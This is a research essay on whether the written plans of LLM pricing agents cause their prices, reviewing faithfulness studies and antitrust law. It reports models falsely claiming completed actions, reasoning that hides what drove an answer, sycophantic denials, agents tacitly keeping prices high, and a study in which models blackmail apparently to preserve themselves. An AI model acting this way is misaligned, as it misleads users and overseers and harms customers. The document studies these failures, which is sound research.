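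The instructions can also outweigh the plan. Under P2, the agent reads a remark about lower prices in every period, alongside its saved note about price wars. If the instructions explain the gap between plan and action, agents with the same plan and history should set different prices under P1 and P2. The implantation experiment made a similar comparison, but it used histories from each group's own runs, so both the histories and the instructions differed.

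### The agent could not do what it planned

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study promises of future action that nothing in an agent's tools or operating set-up can carry out. For example, a chatbot may promise to remind a user of something tomorrow, although it won't run again until the user writes. The agent may lack the ability, it may not be running at the right time, or the action may depend on someone it can't direct. Unlike a broken promise, an empty one is detectable as soon as the agent makes it, because whether it is empty depends only on the set-up.

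Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which had no tools and no description of their limits, made an empty promise or claimed to have already done the task in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, and usually told the user that it couldn't help or how to get the same result another way. An automatic checker produced these figures, and it sometimes mistook an honest refusal for an empty promise. Allowing for that, the rate for the small models is still at least 31.5%. (GPT-6.1 Sol was also the model behind the checker, so it judged its own responses.)

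Telling the small models that they could not act between messages reduced their failure rate to 25.0%. Even when the small models had a tool for saving notes for later conversations, in 10.4% of their responses they claimed to have saved something when they hadn't.

Pricing agents can easily lose information between periods. A plan to hold a price for five periods survives only if the agent copies it into each new plan. By period 150, the market history no longer includes period 5, so the agent knows which price worked well then only if its notes still mention it. An agent can also promise not to start a price war, but it can't guarantee that there won't be one, because its rival may start it.

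If an agent abandons its plan because it lacks the text or data needed to follow it, it should do so when that information disappears and return to the plan once it has the information again. A different explanation is needed if the agent cuts its price while it can still read its plan.

### The agent judged correctly and acted otherwise

Sometimes a model works out what to do and then does something else. Schmied and colleagues tested this by asking the largest Gemma 2 model to calculate a score for each button. The score combines the button's average reward so far with a bonus if the model has rarely tried it. The best strategy is to press the button with the highest score.

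The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. Even then, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction), it chose the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. The main problem seems to have been that it didn't try new buttons, since it did almost as well as the best strategy when the experimenters had it try every button at the start.

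A pricing agent with this weakness would often plan to test new prices but then return to a familiar one. That would help it keep a plan to hold at 1.80 if 1.80 was the best price it had tried. But if it had once earned 41 in a single period by undercutting its rival, the same weakness could lead it to return to that lower price, even after correctly writing that another cut would start a price war.

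Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, propose a measure for this kind of failure:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

Both expected values are calculated from the agent's beliefs, true or not. Suppose a pricing agent and its rival both charge 1.92, and the agent considers cutting its price to 1.66. It believes there is a 90% chance that the rival will start a price war in the next period and a 10% chance that the rival won't react. Over two periods, holding the price earns 67.4 and cutting it earns an expected 65.2, so an agent that cuts has a gap of 2.2. If the agent instead puts the chance of a price war at 70%, cutting earns an expected 68.9, and there is no gap. The cut alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent acted against its own judgement.

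Okcu and colleagues measured the gap between beliefs and actions in gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model, as it moved around a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activations and its preferences from its past moves. Reasoning seems to have narrowed the gap, which averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

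These numbers are hard to interpret, however, because the estimated preferences predicted the model's moves poorly. They were right 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Errors in the estimates, especially before reasoning, may explain part of the apparent gap.

More direct evidence comes from three cases in which the model moved into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly said that a wall blocked that direction. Three selected examples can't show how common this is, but the model also often switched its preferred move without correcting a mistake about its surroundings. It switched six times on average before settling on a move, and only 2.1% of the switches Okcu and colleagues checked coincided with a change in whether its answers about the grid were correct.

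In a pricing market, we would expect such an agent to correctly explain why it shouldn't cut its price and then immediately cut it, even though nothing new had appeared in the history. This would be similar to the poker hands in which Claude Haiku 4.5 called when, by its own numbers, it should have raised.

### The reason was a rationalisation

The concern about price wars may never have influenced the agent's price. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning that a model generates after it has reached its conclusion. Such reasoning may still appear before the conclusion in the text, as GPT-5.2's plans do.

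*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes rationalising a choice from reasoning that breaks down through gaps or contradictions. If an agent argues for holding its price at 1.80 and then charges 1.70, its reasoning has broken down. An agent that charges 1.80 out of habit but writes that it wants to avoid a price war has rationalised its choice, and nothing looks wrong because the price fits the stated reason.

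#### Hints that models don't mention

Much of the research on rationalisation tests whether models mention hints that change their answers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) lists Turpin and colleagues (2023) among the early users of this test and Chen and colleagues (2025) among the later ones. In their own version, Zaman and Srivastava added a remark to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to that answer without mentioning the professor in its reasoning, the test counted the reasoning as unfaithful. Three small models gave unfaithful reasoning, by this measure, in at least 80% of the cases where they switched.

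Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these failures are omissions rather than false accounts. They took reasoning a model had written after seeing the hint, attached it to the question without the hint, and asked the model for an answer. The hinted answer became more likely even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint, so the reasoning had carried some of the hint's influence.

Some of the reasoning counted in this result as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it, because the model that checked for mentions found only 31% of those that human readers found. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

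We can't infer how often agents break their plans from a high rate of unfaithful reasoning, because omitting an influence is different from acting against a plan. In the hint tests, a model can argue for answer B, choose B, and fail only because it didn't mention the professor. A pricing agent would do the equivalent if it planned to hold its price at 1.80 and did so, but didn't mention that it was copying its last forty prices. An agent could also honestly describe everything that influenced its plan and still cut its price a period later.

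#### Contradictory answers with plausible reasons

Models also rationalise without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, and collected ten answers to each question. It counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was much more accurate on one version than on the other and its mistakes followed a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question.

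For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, because they are in different hemispheres. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it usually answered no again, this time on the grounds that such a comparison makes little sense for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, so we notice the problem only when we compare them.

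The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. These models are now old, and the low rates for the best of them suggest that this form of rationalisation was already rare in good reasoning models. Some of the unfaithful pairs also have a more innocent explanation, since the wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, and the model may then reason honestly from those facts. But in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the models changed their arguments without changing the facts.

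Pricing plans are harder to test this way because they have no correct answer. An agent inclined to cut its price could write in one period that it wants to gain market share and in the next that it needs to respond to its competitor. Its stated reasons would then change more than its prices. In Keppo and colleagues' market, agents gave the same reason for quite different prices, which also suggests that stated reasons and prices are only loosely connected.

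#### Reasoning after the answer is fixed

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer by cutting off its reasoning after each sentence and making it answer immediately. Across three open reasoning models and four sets of maths, logic and science problems, confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. Gemma 4 reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning on average, depending on the problem set, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Both models' later reasoning often included checks or doubts about an answer that was by then unlikely to change.

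The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard maths problems. The model kept its answer in 95% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, and in 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the second test also removed all the later reasoning, where the model might have noticed the errors.

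So even a model that rationalises late in its reasoning may depend on what it wrote earlier. However, Scalena and colleagues did not test agents, and they kept only problems that the model could not solve without reasoning. Okcu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their grid world, although the model settled on a choice more gradually. It reached its final choice about halfway through its reasoning, typically 523 tokens (word-like pieces of text) before stating it.

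Text can strongly affect a model's choice before that choice is firm. Okcu and colleagues showed the model one grid position with partial reasoning from a different position. The model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that fit the borrowed reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made in the position shown. If pricing agents behave similarly, what an agent writes early in the current period could easily override a plan it saved in the last one.

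A rationalised plan should match the agent's price while the market is calm, because the agent writes the plan to fit what it is already doing. A mismatch would appear when conditions change. Suppose an agent has held its price at 1.80 out of habit and has explained this as an aim to avoid a price war. If its rival drops to 1.75, the agent may immediately undercut that price, because the stated aim never kept its own price up. An agent that was guided by that aim might also lower its price, but it should be more reluctant to go below its rival.

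### Training can change the connection

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that this does not reward sound intermediate steps or an honest account of them. But in their tests on hard maths problems, the reasoning models took fewer unacknowledged illogical shortcuts than ordinary models from the same developers. Rewarding only the answer evidently does not necessarily make the written reasoning worse.

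Training can also target the reasoning directly. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method that teaches models to admit when they exploit a flaw in their task, which reduced undetected cases from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava caution that the method's tests closely resembled its training data, so it may not work as well on other tasks. They also worry that training models to mention hints could teach them to pass the test without describing their reasoning more accurately.

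Schmied and colleagues found that training small Gemma 2 models on the rewards from the button game made them try more buttons and copy the most frequent one less often. A pricing agent trained on profit might similarly get better at acting on its plans, or it might learn to earn more while its plans stayed the same. We can't tell from the GPT-4 results which of these has happened in newer models.

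### How the explanations differ in practice

More than one explanation can apply to the same price cut. The table shows what each would look like on its own.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern | Distinguishing observation |
|---|---|---|
| Vague plan | Prices vary widely without clearly breaking the plan | Agents keep closely to plans that name a price |
| New information | Departures follow a rival's cut or unexpected sales | The new price is a sensible response to the news |
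| Market history outweighs the plan | Plans to hold succeed and plans to change fail | A different history changes the price under the same plan |
| Instructions outweigh the plan | Prices lean the same way whatever the agent plans | The same plan and history lead to different prices under P1 and P2 |
| Missing means | Plans lapse when the agent loses text or data it needs | The agent resumes the plan when it has them again |
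| Correct judgement, different action | Cuts come without news, right after the agent warns against them | The agent can still name the price that fits its plan |
| Rationalisation | Plans match prices in calm periods but not when a rival cuts | The price stays the same when the stated concern is replaced |

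## What evidence would show that a plan drives an action?

A plan drives a price if the price depends causally on the plan, in the sense defined earlier. Measuring the strength of this dependence requires comparing average prices under different plans.

### The effect of a plan

Let H be the market history an agent sees, L the plan in its file, and P the price it sets next (not to be confused with the instruction texts P1 and P2). The model's answers vary, so we need an average:

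m(h, l) = average of P over many reruns in which the experimenter sets H to h and L to l

Here h is one particular history and l one particular plan. The instructions and everything else the agent reads stay the same. The effect of having plan l instead of another plan, k, is

effect of the plan = m(h, l) − m(h, k)

Suppose a pricing agent is given the same history with either a plan to avoid a price war or a plan about something irrelevant. If its price is four cents higher on average with the avoidance plan, then the change of plan caused the increase. The experimenter has to choose the plan, because agents that write different plans on their own usually have different histories too, and those could also explain the difference in price.

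We can also ask how much of an instruction text's effect passes through the plan. Write m₁ for the average price of P1 agents and m₂ for that of P2 agents. Let l₁ and l₂ be the plans that P1 and P2 agents write when they see the same history h. Then

difference between the instructions = m₁(h, l₁) − m₂(h, l₂)

part that passes through the plan = m₂(h, l₁) − m₂(h, l₂)

and the share is the part divided by the difference. In an invented example, P1 agents charge 1.80 and P2 agents charge 1.70 at the same history. When the P2 agents receive the plans that P1 agents wrote, they charge 1.73. The plans close 0.03 of a gap of 0.10, so their share is 30%. The other 0.07 reaches the price in other ways. For example, a P1 agent reads its instructions again when it sets the price, and it writes a new plan under their influence.

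The experimenter can't take the plans from ordinary P1 and P2 runs, because prices in the two kinds of run soon diverge. A P1 agent might plan to hold its price at 1.95 when the P2 agents have never charged more than 1.75. Both kinds of agent therefore have to write their plans after seeing the same history.

The share may also depend on which instructions the plans are paired with. Giving the P2 plans to P1 agents might lower their prices by 0.05 instead of 0.03, if a cautious plan has more effect alongside cautious instructions. Because the history stays fixed, the share also leaves out effects that build up over time. For example, plans that raise prices slightly in the first ten periods change the history that agents see in period 100.

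### Tests that leave the plan alone

The easiest test is to compare each plan with the price that follows. This can show when an agent plans to hold its price at 1.80 but charges 1.60. However, a match is weak evidence that the plan affected the price. The test also depends on interpreting the plan correctly, and the poker study's keyword search often got this wrong.

A better test is to predict the price from the history and then check whether adding the plan improves the prediction. If it does, the plan contains information that the predictor didn't get from the history. But the plan may only reveal what the model was going to do anyway.

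An agent's statements can help predict its actions without causing them, as an experiment by Okcu and colleagues shows. They asked their grid-world agent factual questions, such as whether there was a wall next to it, and used the answers to predict when it would turn from a good move to a worse one. Adding the answers raised the accuracy of the predictions from 0.273 to 0.334, where 1 is perfect. The answers came from separate calls that the agent never saw while choosing its move, so they can't have caused the move.

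A plan may drive an agent's price without improving predictions of that price. If the agent always writes the same plan after the same history, a good predictor that already uses the history gains nothing from the plan, even if the agent would have charged a different price without it.

### Tests that edit the text

Many of the current text-editing tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They used four edits:

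- **Truncation:** cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for the answer.
- **Added mistakes:** put an error into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- **Paraphrase:** have another model reword the reasoning without seeing the question, so that it can't slip in the right answer.
- **Filler:** replace the reasoning with dots.

The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked no better than leaving it out, while rewording it worked about as well as the original, so the benefit seems to have come from what the reasoning meant. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on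 its reasoning when it could have answered without it. A pricing agent may likewise rely on its plan mainly when the right price is hard to work out from the history.

**Deleting the plan** shows whether the agent can do without it, but a change in price doesn't show that the plan's content was responsible. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one type of agent saved only short summaries of the lessons it had learned from earlier tasks. It completed fewer web tasks when the researchers removed the summaries, but about as many as before when they replaced them with unrelated advice or strings of symbols. Someone who only deleted the summaries would have wrongly concluded that the agent was applying the lessons.

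Zhao and colleagues studied other agents that saved both summaries and full records of successful attempts. Damaging the records usually hurt the agents' performance, while damaging the summaries made little difference. This was true of GPT-4o and of newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. A pricing agent's market history resembles the records and its notes resemble the summaries, so there is some reason to expect the history to matter more than the plan.

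But these experiments measured success, and an agent can act differently without succeeding less often. Two pricing agents each earn about 33.3 whether they both charge 1.85 or both charge 2.00, so a plan could move prices by 15 cents with little effect on profits. A pricing plan is also about the agent's current market, whereas the summaries were about earlier tasks.

Paraphrasing the plan shows how much the wording matters. If changing "avoid drastic price drops" to "don't lower the price sharply" moved the price as much as substituting a plan to undercut, the agent would be reacting to something other than the plan's meaning. If rewording has no effect, the agent may be following the meaning or ignoring the plan altogether. This test is therefore useful only alongside an edit that does change the price.

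Replacing the agent's plan with neutral text, and separately with an opposite plan, can show whether the plan drives the price. Neutral text shows how the agent sets prices when it has something to read but no plan. If the plan drives the price, an opposite plan should move the price the other way.

Zaman and Srivastava use a filler test that replaces a model's reasoning with a single "..." and scores the reasoning 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. This scoring is a poor fit for prices, which vary between reruns even without an edit.

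Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, compared several replacements for an agent's reasoning in one experiment. Their agents organised files but had to leave locked ones alone. The system occasionally announced that it had switched a file's lock without saying whether the file was now locked, so the agents had to work this out from earlier messages. The researchers put each replacement text where the reasoning would normally go and counted how often the agent's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one.

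| Text before the action | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| Dots, as long as the agent's own reasoning | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning the model wrote in a different episode | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| A correct table of all the locks | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| The agent's own reasoning | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Each figure comes from only 25 to 128 attempts, but the advantage of the agent's own reasoning is large. When a correct table of the locks replaced that reasoning, the agents still often moved files that the table listed as locked.

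Mouseli and Moayedi then swapped reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in none of 114 cases after its own reasoning, but in 43 of them after reasoning written for the unlocked version. When the researchers edited only the statements about the lock in the agent's own reasoning, its decision about moving the file changed in just one case. The agent seems to have followed the conclusion in the text rather than what the text said about the lock. If pricing agents are similar, editing the sentence about price wars may have little effect on their prices as long as the plan still ends with "hold at 1.80".

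### Tests in which the model writes the alternatives

An experimenter can also let the model write the replacement text. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for individual sentences in a 14-billion-parameter model's solutions to ten hard maths problems:

1. Stop the reasoning just before a sentence S.
2. Let the model continue 100 times from that point, and another 100 times with S in place.
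3. From the continuations without S, keep those whose next sentence means something different from S.
4. Compare the final answers.

They define the sentence's importance as

importance = D(answers without S ‖ answers with S)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions move apart. It doesn't show the direction of a change, so for prices a simple difference between averages would be more useful.

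Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences setting out a plan or expressing doubt mattered more than calculations. A simpler method, which stopped the model after each sentence and demanded an answer, ranked calculations highest. They explain that a plan can determine which calculations the model does later, and demanding an immediate answer hides this effect. A pricing experiment that stops after one price likewise misses any effect the plan has on later prices.

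In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to test the stated motives of four reasoning models in a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Because a model can repeat an idea after an experimenter removes it, they kept resampling until the idea no longer came back. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to eliminate, and removing them barely changed what the models did. Removing sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect.

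A stated concern about price wars could have little effect on the price, even if the recommendation next to it has an effect. Removing the sentence that states the concern would not remove a motive that the model never wrote down. Fish and colleagues suggest that P1 agents have such a motive, and resampling the plans would not rule it out.

An experimenter could have a pricing agent write 50 plans from the same history, then give each plan to a fresh copy of the agent with that history. This would work like a randomised trial, because chance alone would decide which plan each copy received. If the copies whose plans warned of a price war charged more, some difference between the plans must have been the cause. It might not be the warning itself, since plans with a warning may also name higher prices. Deleting only the warning from some of the plans would help show whether it affects the price.

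Finding enough plans that mention a price war could be difficult. Fewer than one in a hundred of GPT-4's plans did, so a sample of 50 would usually contain none. It would be easier with agents like the DeepSeek ones in Lee's markets, whose notes mention price wars in about half of all periods.

Resampling can also measure how much of an instruction's effect passes through the text. Macar and colleagues tested this with reasoning that a model wrote after seeing a hint towards a wrong answer, which the reasoning didn't mention. Like Zaman and Srivastava, they moved this reasoning to the same question without the hint, but they supplied only the opening sentences and let the model finish. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they supplied more sentences, usually without a sudden jump. A similar test that swapped P1 and P2 plans might show that P1 raises prices by making many plans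 slightly more cautious, though most of them never mention a price war.

### Tests inside the network

With an open model, researchers can also look at the numbers the network computes as it reads the plan, called activations. In activation patching, they copy some activations from one run into another and see how far the output follows. Mouseli and Moayedi measure this with a fraction that, for prices, would be

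R = (patched price − price with neutral plan) / (price with avoidance plan − price with neutral plan)

Suppose an agent charges 1.76 with a neutral plan and 1.80 with an avoidance plan. If copying in the activations from the words of the avoidance plan raises the neutral-plan price to 1.79, that is three quarters of the difference, so R is 0.75. Most of the effect would then pass through the activations at those words. Copying the activations from the words of the new plan instead could show whether the old plan affects the price mainly by changing the new one.

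In the file task, the agent's action depended mostly on activations from the history, while its answer to a direct question about a lock depended mostly on activations from the question itself. Asking a pricing agent whether it is worried about a price war may therefore tell us little about how it sets its price.

Bogdan and colleagues tried a different method, blocking the network's attention to one sentence and measuring how its predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. They consider this substantial because the two methods measure different kinds of influence, but it seems too weak for one method to replace the other.

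Researchers can also easily find information in a network that doesn't control the action. Okcu and colleagues could predict from activations how settled their agent was on a move. But when they pushed those activations towards a different move, the agent made that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random push. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases. They caution that the information might still affect the action in a way their edits missed. A failed edit to the activations is therefore weaker evidence that a plan doesn't drive the action than a failed edit to the plan's text.

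### Why borrowed text can mislead

An agent may follow text it didn't write as if it were an instruction, which would make plans seem to affect actions more than they do. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to their agent's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. The agent always switched to that move when it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, and it switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

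The agent may also ignore borrowed text because it doesn't fit what comes before. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical objections. Sentences written by hand, or by the same model in a different context, had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning worked much better when the model wrote them at the point of insertion, and in some cases they prevented blackmail completely.

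These opposite results may be partly due to when the model had to act. Okcu and colleagues required a move immediately after the added sentence, whereas Macar and colleagues let the model continue reasoning, and it often dismissed or overwrote the inserted text. A pricing agent could likewise reject an edited old plan when it writes its new one, but it has much less opportunity to reject an edit to the new plan itself.

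Fish and colleagues implanted sentences from other runs, so either problem could have affected their results.

### An experiment on price-war plans

A good experiment has to define a price war before anyone sees the results, so that researchers can't choose whichever definition makes the plans look most effective. One workable approach is to take saved histories in which both firms' prices have been stable for ten periods and make two copies of each. In one copy, the rival cuts its price by 10 cents, and the agent counts as escalating if it then charges less than the rival's new price. In the other, the rival keeps its price unchanged, and the agent counts as starting a price war if it charges at least 5 cents less than the rival.

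Suppose both firms have been charging 1.80 and the rival drops to 1.70. The agent would earn the most in that period by charging about 1.57, which yields a profit of 32.1, compared with 30.4 for matching the rival. An agent that doesn't undercut therefore gives up some immediate profit.

The experimenter would then rerun the next period with different saved plans:

| Saved plan | Purpose |
|---|---|
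| The agent's own plan, unedited | Shows how much prices vary between reruns |
| The agent's own plan, reworded | Shows whether wording alone changes the price |
| A neutral plan, such as keeping clear records | Shows the effect of losing the agent's own plan |
| "Don't price below the competitor, because this could start a price war" | Tests the avoidance plan against the neutral one |
| The same advice, but because "customers distrust discounts" | Tests whether the concern about price wars matters |
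| A plan to undercut the competitor | Tests whether the price moves the other way |
| New plans the agent writes at this history, with and without a price-war warning | Tests whether the results hold for the agent's own text |

Implantation had no neutral plan and always erased the insights along with the old plan. Here, the experimenter would erase the insights in only half of the reruns, to isolate the effect of erasing them.

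Changing the reason given for the advice may not show whether the agent takes retaliation into account, since both reasons support holding the price. Researchers could also tell some agents that the market closes after this period. A price war would then be impossible, so an agent that holds its price only to avoid one should be willing to undercut, while an agent that simply follows the advice would still hold its price.

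#### Old and new plans

The experiment should edit the saved plan and the newly written plan separately. In the file task, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts without reasoning and in about 2% with fresh reasoning. Also keeping its earlier reasoning made little difference in eight-turn episodes, but lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7% in sixteen-turn episodes. A pricing agent's new plan may similarly matter more than its old one.

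Old notes can be harmful when circumstances change. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 cases where a note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then locked the file. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 cases when it could see its old notes and in 10 when it couldn't. Similarly, a pricing agent might keep to "hold at 1.80" after its rival has cut to 1.70. It would avoid a price war, but only because it failed to take the cut into account.

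To edit the new plan, the experimenter would stop the model after it writes its observations, insert a plan and let it finish the form. The old and new plans could each contain either text about avoiding price wars or neutral text. Testing all four combinations would show whether the old plan still affects the price when the new one is fixed. For models that reason before filling in the form, the experimenter would also have to edit that reasoning. This is possible with open models, but developers of closed models often don't allow it.

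#### Later periods

Each change should be tested on histories from early, middle and late in a run, and the market should continue for perhaps 50 periods afterward. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) has a useful design for this, though it studies web tasks. It shows an agent the same advice only at the first step, at every step, or only after the first few actions, then tests whether the advice changes the agent's action, whether the change lasts, and whether the agent recovers if the advice was bad. In a pricing market, researchers could show the warning once and check whether the agent copies it into later plans and whether prices stay up after it disappears.

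#### Analysis and cost

The analysis should treat each run, rather than each price, as one observation. For each run, the researchers would average the reruns under each plan and take the difference between plans. With 40 runs, and assuming that these differences have a standard deviation of 10 cents, the standard error is

0.10 / √40 ≈ 0.016

An experiment of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.4 cents. The chance of detecting an effect on how often agents escalate would need a similar calculation.

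Testing seven saved plans in 40 runs takes 16,800 model calls, with each plan tested at three periods, with and without a price cut, and ten reruns of each combination. Continuing each run for 50 periods under each plan takes another 28,000 calls. Together, this is about as many calls as 75 ordinary runs. Editing the new plans would require more.

The researchers should repeat the experiment with several current models from different developers, because even closely related models can differ. For example, when a file's lock had changed once during the episode, swapping the reasoning redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

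#### What would count against the claim

The claim is that agents avoid price wars because they planned to. Several results would count against it:

- Agents escalate equally often with avoidance plans and neutral plans, in an experiment large enough to detect a meaningful difference.
- Rewording a plan changes prices as much as reversing its meaning.
- Borrowed avoidance plans reduce escalation, but plans the agents write themselves don't. The agents would then be obeying inserted text, and their own plans would not be what keeps prices up.
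- Avoidance plans raise prices when the rival does nothing but don't reduce escalation after a cut. The plans would then be a general push towards higher prices.

If agents hold their prices equally often whatever reason the plan gives, and still hold them when the market is about to close, then their plans drive their prices but the concern about price wars does not. If the warning reduces escalation in the next period but has no effect ten periods later, it can prevent one price cut but doesn't explain why prices are still high after 250 periods.

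## What can a written plan tell a firm or a regulator?

A manager who finds "hold at 1.80 to avoid a price war" in an agent's saved file will probably just read the plan, without running thousands of simulations to test it. An investigator may do the same two years later. How much either can learn from reading the plan depends on what they want to know.

The manager may want to **forecast** the agent's next prices. A plan used for this must reliably match those prices and be specific enough to rule others out, but it doesn't have to cause them. Even a rationalised plan can forecast prices well, but it may fail once a rival cuts its price, which is when the manager most needs a forecast.

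An agent's stated concern about price wars explains high prices only if that concern helped to produce them. A saved plan can't show this on its own.

A court may want evidence of what people at the firm intended. A plan can matter here even if it had no effect on the price. If a sales director read "keep prices high as long as the competitor does" in the agent's plan every week and left the agent running, the plan is evidence of what the director knew. A plan that nobody read is much weaker evidence, however accurately it describes the agent's reasoning.

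### A merchant who asks beforehand

Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who does not want to price noncompetitively and checks with the model before using it. In October 2024, they asked GPT-4, through the paid version of ChatGPT, whether its help with prices would lead the user to collude with other sellers or form a cartel. It replied, "No, I won't help you collude with other sellers or form a cartel," and added that many jurisdictions consider such conduct illegal and unethical. Yet the GPT-4 agents in the main experiment reached prices above the competitive level without being told to.

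The reply was not necessarily a lie, because the question and the pricing task are quite different. People usually understand a cartel as an agreement between firms, and the pricing agents never exchanged a message, so the reply could be literally true of them. The model in the chat also had no market history or saved plan to draw on. To lie, it would have had to expect high prices and deny it, and nothing in the exchange suggests it had worked out what would happen over 300 periods. Fish and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may be an example of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear.

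For the merchant, the reply failed as a forecast. The merchant needed to know what the agent would charge, but asked about cartels. A better question would be "What would you charge if my rival and I were both at 1.80?" But models have done poorly at predicting their own behaviour, so the merchant would learn more from a trial run in a simulated market than from any answer.

If every merchant in a market relied on the same reassurance, customers could pay high prices that no merchant intended. Each merchant could also honestly show the reply to an investigator as a sign of good faith.

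### What the law requires beyond high prices

High prices that firms reach independently are mostly legal. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, argues that the law tolerates such tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain without communicating. If AI agents can easily sustain it, that reason becomes weaker.

In the US, the main law against price-fixing requires an agreement, or a "meeting of the minds". Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, discussed how this applies to language models in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. In his example, two competitors feed confidential data into the same pricing model and follow its recommendations. Prosecutors could treat this as an agreement if each firm understood that its data would shape the prices recommended to the other.

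Glad said that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". A firm can't defend itself by saying that the model chose the price, because what matters is what people knew and how they acted on it. He stressed that he was not announcing a theory for bringing charges.

Recent US cases mostly concern software that several competitors share. According to Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*, the Justice Department argued in March 2025 that competitors' use of a shared pricing algorithm can be automatically illegal, even if they don't always use it in the same way. In November 2025, it obtained a court judgment requiring RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, to use only rental data that is at least twelve months old. But in two hotel cases, courts dismissed the claims mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the competitors themselves.

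The agents in Fish and colleagues' market shared no confidential data and saw only each other's past prices. If both had written "avoid a price war" in their plans, an investigator would have found two similar plans, which do not amount to an agreement.

EU law is somewhat broader, because it also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* cites the Eturas case, which established that collusion through a shared IT system can be illegal without an explicit agreement. Firms could avoid liability by publicly distancing themselves from the collusion or reporting it to the authorities. EU law still allows firms to watch their rivals' prices and respond to them independently.

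It is unclear how far these rules apply to agents that collude on their own. MLex reports that a European Commission official, McCallum, believes the EU's framework allows enforcers to pursue algorithmic collusion, and that a large review of pricing algorithms has found possible "red flags". By September 2025, the Commission's chief competition economist, Emanuele Tarantino, had said that the risk of agents colluding on their own requires "serious reflections", according to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*.

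Under either system, "avoid a price war" is weak evidence. A petrol station owner who decides alone not to undercut the station across the road could lawfully write the same thing. The phrase also doesn't imply high prices, since an agent at the Nash price of 1.47 has reason not to go lower too. A plan that mentioned a rival's unpublished prices, or a promise from the rival, would be much stronger evidence.

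### A written warning and a hidden penalty

A regulator could also try to change what agents do by changing what they read. Garra tested this with DeepSeek-V3.1, using seven runs for each combination of instruction text and intervention. He measures overpricing with the index

Δ = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

over the last 50 periods. It is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. Without any intervention, P1 agents charged 1.730 on average, so their index was 0.257 / 0.452, or about 0.569.

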